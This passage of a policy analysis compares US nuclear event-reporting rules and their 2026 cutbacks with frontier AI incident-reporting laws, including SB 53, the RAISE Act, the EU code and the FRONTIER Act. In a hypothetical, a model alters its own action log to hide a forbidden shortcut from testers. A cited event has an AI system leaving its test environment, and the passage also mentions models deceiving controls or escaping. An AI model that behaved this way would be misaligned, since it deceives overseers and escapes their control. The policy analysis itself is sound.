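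The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the decision in Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), saying it reflected the industry's high safety performance and would let both sides concentrate on what matters most. Wright voted to approve the plan and wrote in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the staff's positions had a strong analytical foundation. One commissioner praised the extra flexibility for resident inspectors, who know their own plants best.

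At least one NRC staff member formally disagreed with part of the plan, a change in the threshold for recording minor findings. The agency kept the objection out of the public version. According to the staff paper, licensees must still correct problems below the new threshold. But with fewer minor findings on record, inspectors may find it harder to notice that a plant repeatedly reports late.

The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warned that the NRC's reforms must not weaken public confidence in the agency's independent oversight. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, criticised the agency's approach to security, where the proportional cut in inspection is larger.

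Resident inspectors will stay at every plant, which preserves the main way of noticing unreported events. But their own routine inspections will shrink by 232 hours a year, and they will take on some work that regional specialists used to do. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) directs the staff to train them for that work.

The Commission changed two inspections relevant to missing reports. The staff had proposed folding the team inspection of corrective action programmes into smaller yearly checks. The Commission kept the team inspection but reduced the team's size and scheduled it every three years instead of every two. It also cut engineering inspection more than the staff had asked. The staff wanted a 175-hour inspection each year, down from an average of 280 hours, but the Commission chose one every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Engineering inspectors look for hidden design flaws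 in safety systems, and these flaws may cause no visible event until an accident.

The Commission also ordered a review of the combined effects of its regulatory changes within 24 months of the final rules under the executive order, and said the staff could adjust inspection again if safety performance declined significantly. The staff could misjudge safety performance by relying on counts of licensee event reports and inspection findings, because both could fall if licensees reported less and inspectors looked less. Searching plants' own problem records for events that should have been reported would be a more reliable check.

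## Reports that were not needed, and the effort to remove them

Needless reports are easier to study than missing ones because they all reach the regulator. The NRC can count the calls it could not use, estimate what they cost, and ask licensees which ones they want to stop making. It has no similar record of problems that nobody reported. Arguments for shortening the list of reportable events have therefore usually had better data behind them than arguments for keeping or extending it.

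Licensees retract some needless calls because the events turn out not to meet any reporting criterion. Other calls concern events that do meet a criterion but are of no use to the NRC, such as those in the early 1980s about workers who went to hospital with chest pains. Clearer wording and longer deadlines can reduce retractions, but the NRC has to change which events must be reported to stop the correct but useless calls.

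### Starting broad and cutting back

The NRC wrote its 1980 list of twelve reportable events in a hurry after Three Mile Island, then removed or narrowed parts of it in 1983, 1992 and 2000. Using data from 2000 to 2022, NRC staff calculated how often a reactor produces each kind of nonemergency notification. The rates add up to about 3.6 notifications a year per reactor. The staff prepared this analysis in about 2024 for a draft rule that would have reduced the total to about one a year.

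The number of reports before and after each amendment is a poor measure of the amendment's effect, because the plants were changing too. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s, and each avoided shutdown means one fewer call and one fewer LER under any version of the rules. Licensees may also have started reading a criterion more narrowly, as many did with Part 21. To separate these effects, an analyst would have to apply both the old and new criteria to the same year's events.

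Removing unneeded reports has also become slower. The NRC replaced the 1980 list in less than four years. NEI asked for the latest cuts in August 2018, but the Commission did not tell its staff to begin work on a rule until July 2021, and the overhaul that would now change the nonemergency criteria became public in September 2026. An AI regulator might reasonably start with a broad rule and plan to trim it, but it should expect unneeded reports to continue for years unless the rule sets a date for its own review.

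### Why licensees call first and retract later

Suppose staff find a fault at noon that may have disabled a safety system, and they need three days of analysis to be sure. The eight-hour reporting deadline is 8 p.m. If staff wait and the fault proves reportable, the licensee has broken a federal rule, whereas a report that proves unnecessary takes some staff time and an explanation of the retraction.

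In an illustrative case, calling and then retracting costs a company $2,000 in staff time, while missing a required call costs it $100,000 in penalties, extra inspection and lost trust. A company that cared only about these costs would call whenever the chance that a fault was reportable exceeded about 2%. If it found 50 faults, each with a 10% chance of being reportable, it would call in all 50 and, on average, retract 45.

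A retraction rate of 90% would then result from sensible caution. The NRC would have handled 45 calls it didn't need and learned of five real failures up to three days sooner. Whether the earlier notice justifies the unneeded calls depends on what the agency could do with the extra time.

The NRC encouraged this behaviour for decades by telling licensees to report when in doubt and by making retraction easy. The 2024 guidance weakened the incentive for two criteria, seriously degraded and unanalysed conditions, by starting the clock only when the licensee finishes its evaluation. Anyone can use the NRC's database of notifications to calculate how often telephone reports are retracted.

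Retractions, however, seem to account for only a small part of the cost. For the draft rule, NRC staff considered keeping all the criteria and giving licensees more time to report events that might not need prompt action from the agency. They accepted that some licensees would use the extra time to establish that no report was due, and so would avoid a call and a retraction. But they expected this to save very little, because licensees would still have to write the valid notifications and the NRC would still have to review them.

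Licensees do a good deal of evaluation that never leads to a call to the NRC. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), the agency's published response to NEI's petition, includes an industry commenter's estimate that each licensee makes 30 to 40 evaluations a year that end in a decision not to call. At a plant with one reactor, that would be about ten such evaluations for every call. The estimate comes from a single commenter with a stake in the outcome, and the NRC noted that commenters' estimates of the time involved varied significantly.

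Even if the estimate is right, abolishing the calls would not eliminate all of these evaluations, because the written-report rule uses much of the same wording. A licensee that no longer had to decide by 8 p.m. whether a fault "could have prevented" a safety function would still have to decide within 60 days. It would avoid the rush and the telephone call but would still have to do most of the engineering work.

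### The 2018 petition

NEI petitioned the NRC to abolish all nonemergency notifications and keep only the calls that follow a declared emergency. Licensees would still tell the resident inspectors at their plants about events, and the NRC would give those inspectors standard instructions on when to inform its managers.

The industry's best argument was that the calls are required when experienced staff are busiest with the event itself. Those staff have to interpret words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could", which, according to one commenter, lead to strenuous debates inside the company and with the NRC. Meanwhile the resident inspector, who knows the plant and is trained in when to alert managers, has probably already heard about the event. If so, the formal call takes engineers away from the problem to tell the NRC something it already knows.

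Commenters added that the calls contain too little information for other plants to act on. One wrote that training staff on notifications they seldom need to make takes time from other training. Another went further than NEI and proposed abolishing the LER as well, since companies can learn about each other's events through industry databases. That would leave the public and the states dependent on what the industry chose to share.

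The NRC received 16 comments on the petition. Eleven, all from NEI and licensees, supported it. Two private citizens jointly submitted a comment supporting part of it, and a private citizen and a nongovernmental organisation each opposed it. The other two comments were off topic. No state commented at this stage.

The NRC agreed that the rule was due for an update but rejected the argument that resident inspectors make the calls redundant. Licensees tell inspectors about these events voluntarily, since no regulation requires it, and an inspector may not be available when an event happens. The Operations Center has trained staff on duty at all hours, records every call, and can pass information quickly to the rest of the agency. The NRC also pointed out that if inspectors had to take over the reporting, the reports would still be needed and the work would only move from the licensee to the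 government. This is a strong reply, especially since the NRC's voluntary arrangement failed in 1979.

The NRC disagreed only in part with the argument that reporting distracts plant staff. A company knows at once that it is issuing a press release or departing from its technical specifications in an emergency, so reporting takes little more than the phone call. Deciding whether a plant is in an unanalysed condition can take much longer. Some members of the public asked whether a licensee without enough staff to work out if an event was reportable would have enough to deal with the event. The question is fair for a large accident but less so for a minor fault at night, when a small crew has to do both jobs.

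The nongovernmental organisation argued that the seriousness of some conditions may not be apparent at first. It wanted plants to keep calling in shutdowns, departures from technical specifications, degraded safety barriers, unanalysed conditions and starts of safety systems. Its argument challenges the idea of sorting events by importance before anyone reports them. Three Mile Island began with equipment failures that the plant should have withstood, and several hours passed before the NRC's regional office heard of them. If nobody can tell in the first few hours which faults will matter, a rule limited to obviously serious events will miss some of the most important ones.

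State governments have a different concern. Without a federal duty to report promptly, they can struggle to get information from a plant, as North Carolina said in 2000. When the NRC later published the basis for its draft rule, it heard that Connecticut and Vermont might require the notifications it planned to drop. If several states did this, a company with plants in different states could face several lists of reportable events. The NRC created its national LER system in 1983 partly to end that kind of variation between plants.

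### Whether a written report can replace a call

An LER is clearly more useful to engineers at other plants than a few lines of notes from a telephone call, which add little. Industry commenters told NRC that they learn mainly from LERs, inspection reports, NRC's general warnings and a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. They said that engineers often need more information than even an LER provides to tell whether the same problem applies to their plant.

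The call lets the NRC ask questions while the answers can still affect decisions. When the valve in a high-pressure coolant injection system failed to move in November 2025, an NRC officer could ask which other cooling systems were working and when repairs would finish. Sixty days later, the licensee could describe the failure far better, but the period of increased risk would probably be over.

An earlier LER would be a possible compromise, and some commenters on the petition suggested changing its deadline. The NRC replied that a shorter deadline might produce less information about root causes. Its experience with the old 30-day limit supports that concern, as does the 2026 South Texas report, which still gave no cause on day 57.

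The resident inspector could fill part of the gap between the event and the LER. This argument was stronger in 2018, because the NRC has since decided to cut inspectors' routine hours. It also depends on the licensee continuing to volunteer information it no longer has to report.

The dispute would be easier to settle with a record of what the NRC did after each call. If one in five calls about safety-system starts had led officers to ask a useful question or send an inspector, abolishing those calls would lose something valuable, but if only one in 500 had, the industry's case would be strong. Most calls do not lead the agency to activate its incident response programme, but a call can still be useful if it prompts an inspection or a second look. An AI regulator could collect this information from the start by noting on every report whether anyone acted on it and how soon.

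### What the draft rule would have removed

NRC staff did not accept NEI's request in full. Their draft kept calls for emergency departures from the technical specifications, shutdowns that the specifications require, emergency shutdowns of a running reactor, seriously degraded conditions and unanalysed conditions. It removed the other six requirements:

| Call that the draft would have removed | Required event report that would remain |
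|---|---|
| Emergency cooling water entered the reactor's cooling system, or should have | Usually an LER |
| A safety system started because of a genuine signal | LER |
| A fault could have prevented a safety function | LER |
| The licensee planned a news release or notified another government agency | None |
| A contaminated person went to an outside medical facility | None |
| The plant lost much of its ability to assess an emergency, communicate or respond | None |

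Under the draft, the Comanche Peak shutdown of September 2025 and the South Texas shutdown of June 2026 would still have required calls to the NRC. The stuck valve of November 2025 and the electrical fault of February 2026 would have required only an LER. The South Texas call of 1 July 2026, about a reduced ability to handle an emergency, would not have been required, and neither would any other report of that event.

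NRC staff gave three reasons for removing a category of report: the events were not important to safety, did not require prompt action by the agency, or could be followed through other NRC processes. The staff also considered replacing the call about contaminated patients with a licensee event report (LER), but the draft dropped the call without adding one.

The last row of the table is the most questionable. In 2021 the NRC defended this call, saying it might need to act immediately if a plant lost its ability to assess an emergency. It wanted to check quickly that the licensee had a working substitute, such as another set of instruments. NEI argued that the plant's corrective action programme would record the problem, the resident inspector would review it, and it would appear, where appropriate, in a public quarterly inspection report. That report would come too late to tell an officer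 whether the plant could currently manage an accident.

The same call was also the most frequent of those marked for removal, at 0.778 notifications per reactor per year, or about 30% of the reduction. The current rate may be lower, because that average covers 2000 to 2022 and the NRC accepted a narrower test for this criterion in 2014, including the 25% threshold for warning sirens. That change may already have removed many of the least useful calls while keeping those about larger failures.

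The draft also did the opposite of what several members of the public had asked for. The two citizens who partly supported NEI's petition were happy for the NRC to abolish calls that duplicated an LER, but they asked it to keep the three that did not, and the nongovernmental organisation agreed about those three. The draft removed all three and kept only calls about events that usually also lead to an LER.

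There is a reasonable case for this choice, because the NRC needs to hear quickly about events that threaten the reactor, whether or not a written report follows, and may have little to do when a company issues a press release. But it means that duplication was not the main test. Drafters who want to remove only duplicate reports should compare the contents and purposes of the two reports and ask what would remain if they deleted one.

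### How much money the cuts would save

NRC staff estimated the savings over the remaining lives of the reactors now operating, which they put at 1,431 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The figures below are in 2023 dollars, with no discount for savings in later years.

| Who gains or pays | Cost of making the change | Later saving or cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
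| NRC | $332,000 | $5,107,000 saved | $4,775,000 saved |
| Licensees | $309,000 | $3,995,000 saved | $3,686,000 saved |
| State and local governments | $263,000 | $65,000 in further costs | $328,000 lost |
| Total | $904,000 | $9,037,000 saved | $8,133,000 saved |

Removing roughly 2.6 of a reactor's 3.6 yearly calls would save all parties combined about $5,700 per reactor-year. That is about half the cost of preparing one LER, which the NRC estimates takes 80 hours. At the $143 an hour that the staff used for the agency's own labour, 80 hours would cost $11,440.

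More than half of the net saving would go to the NRC. Its staff have to answer each call, question the caller, and write and distribute the notification, whether or not the event mattered. A regulator designing a broad rule should count its own staff's time as well as the companies'.

State and local governments would lose money because some would have to write their own rules and process the notifications. Among licensees, the staff assumed Connecticut's Millstone plant would save nothing because it would keep sending every notification to the NRC or the state.

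Discounting at 7% a year reduces the net saving to about $3.7 million. The staff also ran a simulation that varied their assumptions, and 90% of the results fell between about $1.6 million and $6.1 million. Most of the variation came from the assumed number of notifications that licensees would otherwise make. The saving is therefore very likely positive on the staff's method, though small.

The total in the staff's table implies about eight hours of work for each notification that the rule would avert, although the analysis gives 100. Removing 2.6 notifications per reactor-year over 1,431 reactor-years would avert about 3,700 of them. At 100 hours each, that would save some 370,000 hours. Even at $100 an hour, those hours would be worth $37 million, more than four times the entire net saving. Using the 100-hour figure to estimate the burden of an AI rule would overstate it about twelvefold.

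At eight hours per call, the six removed requirements would account for about 21 hours of work a year at each reactor. That is a modest amount, so the case for cutting them has to rest on when the work falls. The industry's argument about distraction could still hold, because an hour of a shift manager's time is worth more during an event than on a quiet afternoon.

The estimate may understate the time saved, because it counts only the events that licensees would no longer have to report. Licensees also spend time on the 30 to 40 evaluations a year that end without a call. Some of these would become unnecessary, particularly for the three criteria with no matching LER.

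The staff gave no monetary value to the information that the NRC would lose. They listed "improvement in knowledge" and public health among the things the rule would not affect. If they were right, almost any saving justifies the cuts. But if even one in several thousand of the calls no longer made would have led the NRC to prevent an accident, the savings would be trivial compared with the loss. The staff's calculation can't help a reader choose between these possibilities, because the staff assumed the first.

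An AI regulator would have even less information for estimating the value of a lost report. It could still calculate how much harm a report would have to prevent to justify its cost, rather than assume the answer. The NRC's figures imply that each averted call saves roughly $2,200. At that cost, a call would be worth keeping if it had a one in 10,000 chance of preventing $22 million in damage. Officials can then debate whether that chance is realistic, which is more useful than debating whether companies find the paperwork burdensome.

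### The September 2026 proposal

The NRC has since included event and defect reporting in a much wider overhaul of its regulations. *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists eight parts that it would affect, including Part 21 and Part 50, which contains both event reporting rules. The proposal's docket, NRC-2025-1138, is separate from the docket for the draft whose costs NRC staff estimated, NRC-2020-0036.

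According to gHale, the overhaul would update the requirements for nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping generally. That summary does not list which criteria for telephone reports it would remove. The earlier draft is a useful guide to the agency's thinking, but the new proposal may differ. The executive order came after that draft and pushed the NRC towards larger changes, so the new list of deletions could be longer. A drafter who wants to copy the amended rule should work from the text in the docket.

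The timetable was very tight. President Trump's order of 23 May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to issue final rules. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, listed the proposal for 7 May and the final rule for the day of the deadline. But the proposal did not reach the White House office that reviews federal regulations until 17 July, and it was still there on 1 September, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026). The NRC announced it on 11 September.

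*NRC to Bureaucrats* (2026), a page on a website that tracks federal rules, lists the proposal as Federal Register document 2026-19568, with comments due by 9 November, two weeks before the executive order's deadline. In those two weeks, the NRC would have had to answer the comments and send the rule back to the White House for another review. The first review had already lasted 46 days by the start of September, so a final rule by the deadline was very unlikely. Until a final rule takes effect, the existing telephone criteria and Part 21 deadlines still bind licensees and suppliers.

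The effect of the Part 21 rulemaking depends on how the NRC clarifies the rule. It could write into the regulation the narrower reading that the Inspector General's auditors criticised in 2011, under which a defect in an operating plant needs no separate report unless it causes a reportable event. That would remove more paperwork but leave the conflict the auditors saw with the 1974 Act. Or the NRC could state that such a defect needs its own report even if the plant had a working spare. That would probably increase the number of reports, though the rulemaking's stated aims include reducing them.

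## What AI developers must already report, and by when

Harm to people or property, or the release of a model, triggers most of the reports that AI developers must already make to governments. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary code of practice details how developers of general-purpose models can meet them.

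Whether these laws cover a model depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25.

| Law and trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Largest penalty |
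|---|---|---|---|
| California: a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| California: an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| California: any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
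| New York: a critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois: a critical safety incident | 72 hours, or less if the danger is imminent | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois: assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Regular summaries | The state emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
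| EU: a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: training computation above 10^25 operations | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

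The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists who receives reports in Illinois, and Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026) lists the penalties.

The EU code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, much as the NRC sorts telephone reports by urgency. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Companies that haven't signed the code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the EU AI Act.

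The deadlines also start at different points. California counts its 15 days from "discovering" an incident, a word that SB 53 doesn't define. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An Illinois developer therefore can't wait for its engineers to finish an investigation, as a nuclear supplier often can under Part 21.

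### Contents, confidentiality and penalties

California requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Neither state requires the report to include the cause of the incident, how it was corrected, or the model's abilities, all of which would help a regulator judge whether another company might have the same problem. A California developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

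California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services from the state's public records law. The office must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. From January 2027 it will publish one anonymised account of incidents each year, so outsiders won't be able to follow a single AI incident through published reports the way they can follow a reactor shutdown. Illinois will publish the same kind of annual account from January 2028, and it also exempts some incident reports from disclosure. EU officials must protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

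Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report explaining how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. The states could still publish the date of each report and the type of incident without revealing the method.

The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. SB 53 penalises only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

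### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
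- A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

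The jump from two hacking exercises to 31 meets none of the four definitions. The second requires harm, and nobody has been harmed, though the developer's engineers might well conclude that the April version poses a catastrophic risk, since unsupervised cyberattacks are on the list.

The fourth definition comes closest because it doesn't require an injury. Suppose that during one exercise the April version altered the log of its own actions to hide a forbidden shortcut from its testers. The exclusion for tests might not apply, because the exercise was designed to test hacking rather than deception. The developer would then have to decide whether the tampering showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a judgment of degree like those that have caused so much trouble under the nuclear rules. If the model had solved the same 31 exercises without deceiving its testers, the developer would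 have nothing to report.

The definitions also exclude some events that most people would call serious. If a thief copied the April version's weights, SB 53 wouldn't require an incident report until the theft led to death, injury, or catastrophic harm, by which time the state could do little about the theft.

New York and Illinois don't fill these gaps. New York's definition, as IRMI gives it, also requires death or injury for loss of control and uses the same wording on deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions as closely tracking those of the other two states.

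The EU would hear about a theft of model weights sooner, because its code treats their removal as a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that a reasonable suspicion that a model disrupted critical infrastructure is enough to require a report. But there must still be a disruption, a breach or some other harm, so a better test score alone would not require a report.

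California's legislators seem to have wanted SB 53 to cover more than it does. Their findings say that incident reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the bill's definition of a reportable incident doesn't include the emergence of a capability. A nuclear rule written this way would not have required a report of the South Texas shutdown of June 2026, because the shutdown harmed nobody.

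### How late a summary or model report would be

A state is most likely to learn about the April version through California's periodic summaries, because they cover internal use and are required even when no harm has occurred. Suppose the developer records the score of 31 on 10 April 2027, sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, and releases the model on 15 October.

If the developer assesses the new risk quickly, the Office of Emergency Services would receive a summary on 30 June, 81 days after the test. If the assessment isn't finished until July, the developer could wait to report it in the next summary on 30 September, 173 days after the test. A developer with a six-month schedule could take even longer, provided the schedule was reasonable. SB 53 requires the developer to communicate its schedule in writing but doesn't let the office reject it.

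The summary might also contain little information about the jump. A developer must summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk", so one that hasn't assessed the April version has nothing to send. Because SB 53 doesn't prescribe what a summary must contain, a developer that has assessed it could report that the risk remains acceptable without giving the score.

Reports tied to release would come later. California's SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, which in this example happens on 15 October, day 188. Using the model inside the company or giving it to an outside firm mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment.

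The EU code has a similar limitation. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. Under the Act's recitals, a model used only for internal processes is not on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer using the April version to write experimental code could rely on this. It would have a weaker case if its engineers used the model to run the servers behind a public chatbot.

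The EU's notice about computation can arrive much earlier, even before training ends, because a developer often knows in advance how much it will use. But the Commission learns from the notice only that a large model exists or soon will. The March version of the model would probably have crossed the threshold already, so the April version's new abilities wouldn't prompt another notice.

### Company promises and employees' warnings

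Two other provisions of SB 53 could lead a developer to disclose a capability jump. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities and how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and it can be fined for breaking that framework. If a developer promised in its framework to tell the state within three days of crossing one of its capability thresholds, that deadline would be enforceable. The developer could later remove the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

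Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents have legal protection if they warn the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw the score of 31 and thought managers were ignoring the danger could use this route, but would have no duty to report. Section 206 of the 1974 nuclear law is stronger because it requires directors and responsible officers to report.

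### Federal bills and the future of the state laws

The United States had a partial federal precedent for reporting during development. Under a 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required companies to notify it every quarter if they were training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those companies would also have had to answer the department's questions, including questions about tests for dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

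The most detailed replacement is a bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to House committees on 23 July 2026. According to Targeted News Service, Lori Trahan, one of its authors, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow. The provisions described here are from the July version and may change.

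The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It uses California's four kinds of incident, but developers must report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is killed or injured. In a July statement published by Capitol Releases, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited an event in which an AI system left its developer's test environment. If nobody was hurt, California probably wouldn't require a developer to report such an event as a loss of control. The federal bill would if leaving the test environment counts as loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define.

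The bill also counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

A federal law might also replace the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a clause that would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. If Congress passed it, a state probably could not add its own capability trigger. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models.

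California can let developers comply with a federal reporting duty instead of its own, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. New York's office can approve federal alternatives too, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Requiring equivalence could help the states avoid the gap that Part 21 left when it let one report satisfy two duties.

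### Proposals that would reach internal capability

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring a timed report on capability even when no harm has occurred, but it places that duty on an outside verifier. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, whose work would cover both internal use and public releases.

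| Report in the July 2026 bill | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's referral | The verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours | Secretary of Commerce |
| Verifier's assessment | None, since it is periodic | At least every six months | Under Secretary and the developer |
| Developer's summary of risk from internal use | None, since it is periodic | Every three months, or on a schedule that the Under Secretary accepts | Under Secretary |

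The referral could cover the April version. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the verifier wouldn't have to wait for an attack. The Secretary could then restrict the model, even inside the company, initially for up to 45 days. The process is weakest at the start, because the 72 hours follow the verifier's determination, and the verifier can't make one until it has seen the score and judged what it means. A developer could also reasonably argue that solving 31 exercises doesn't amount to an imminent risk of a billion-dollar attack.

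Two earlier proposals dealt more directly with developers' own test findings. O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could serve both harmful and protective purposes. Developers and others who found evidence of such a capability would report it to a government clearing house, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to prepare defences. For the April version, those might include the makers of the network software it had learned to attack.

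In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research examined internal deployment. They were especially worried about a company using a misaligned system, one that doesn't behave as its developers intended, for AI research. They recommended stronger oversight inside companies and sharing selected information about internal systems with governments. Neither proposal centres on a deadline in hours or days, so a legislator who adopted either would still have to set one.

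U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, defines frontier models by what they can do instead of by the computation used to train them. Under such a definition, a law could cover the April version because of its new hacking ability, even if its extra training had used very little computing power.

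## Choosing what counts as a reportable capability jump

To require a report on the April version, a law would need a trigger that doesn't depend on harm or release. Developers' existing measurements and promises suggest four possible triggers: a model crosses a threshold in the company's own safety framework, capability rises faster than a stated rate, AI leads more than a stated share of the company's research, or the company first makes internal use of a system much more capable than its public one.

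Of the four triggers, first internal use is the easiest for an outsider to verify, because the company's records show when it happened. The other three provide more information about what AI can do, but each depends on a measurement that the developer controls. The table compares each trigger with the nuclear criteria, which are clear-cut rules, tests of what could have happened, or judgments of degree.

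| Trigger | Who measures it | How a developer could avoid it | Nearest nuclear criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in its own framework | The developer, sometimes with outside review | Reword the threshold, or judge the model to be just short of it | Part counterfactual test, part judgment of degree |
| Rise faster than a stated rate | Whoever runs the repeated tests | Spread the gain over several versions, or choose a fast period as the baseline | Bright line with a formula, like the hourly average for radioactive releases |
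| Share of research led by AI | The developer, from its work records | Have a person nominally approve each step | A number that rests on a judgment of degree |
| First internal use | The developer, from access records that an inspector can check | Describe the use as testing | Bright line for the date, judgment of degree for "well beyond" |

### A threshold in the developer's own framework

The leading developers have thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research, which matters because it could speed up progress in every other ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines its threshold in detail. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, either of two findings is enough:

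- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI progress is running, or the company expects it to run, at double the baseline rate, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

The baseline for the second finding is the rate of progress the company would have expected or the best rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research, whichever is faster. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms combined, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

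OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objected that the company never explains how to recognise a superhuman research scientist.

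Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets critical capability levels for machine-learning research. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of the framework to introduce "tracked" levels in some domains. In the chapter that covers research, the tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness, so it wouldn't give early warning about research ability.

Anthropic came close to a threshold of this kind in 2026. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

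METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. That week, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

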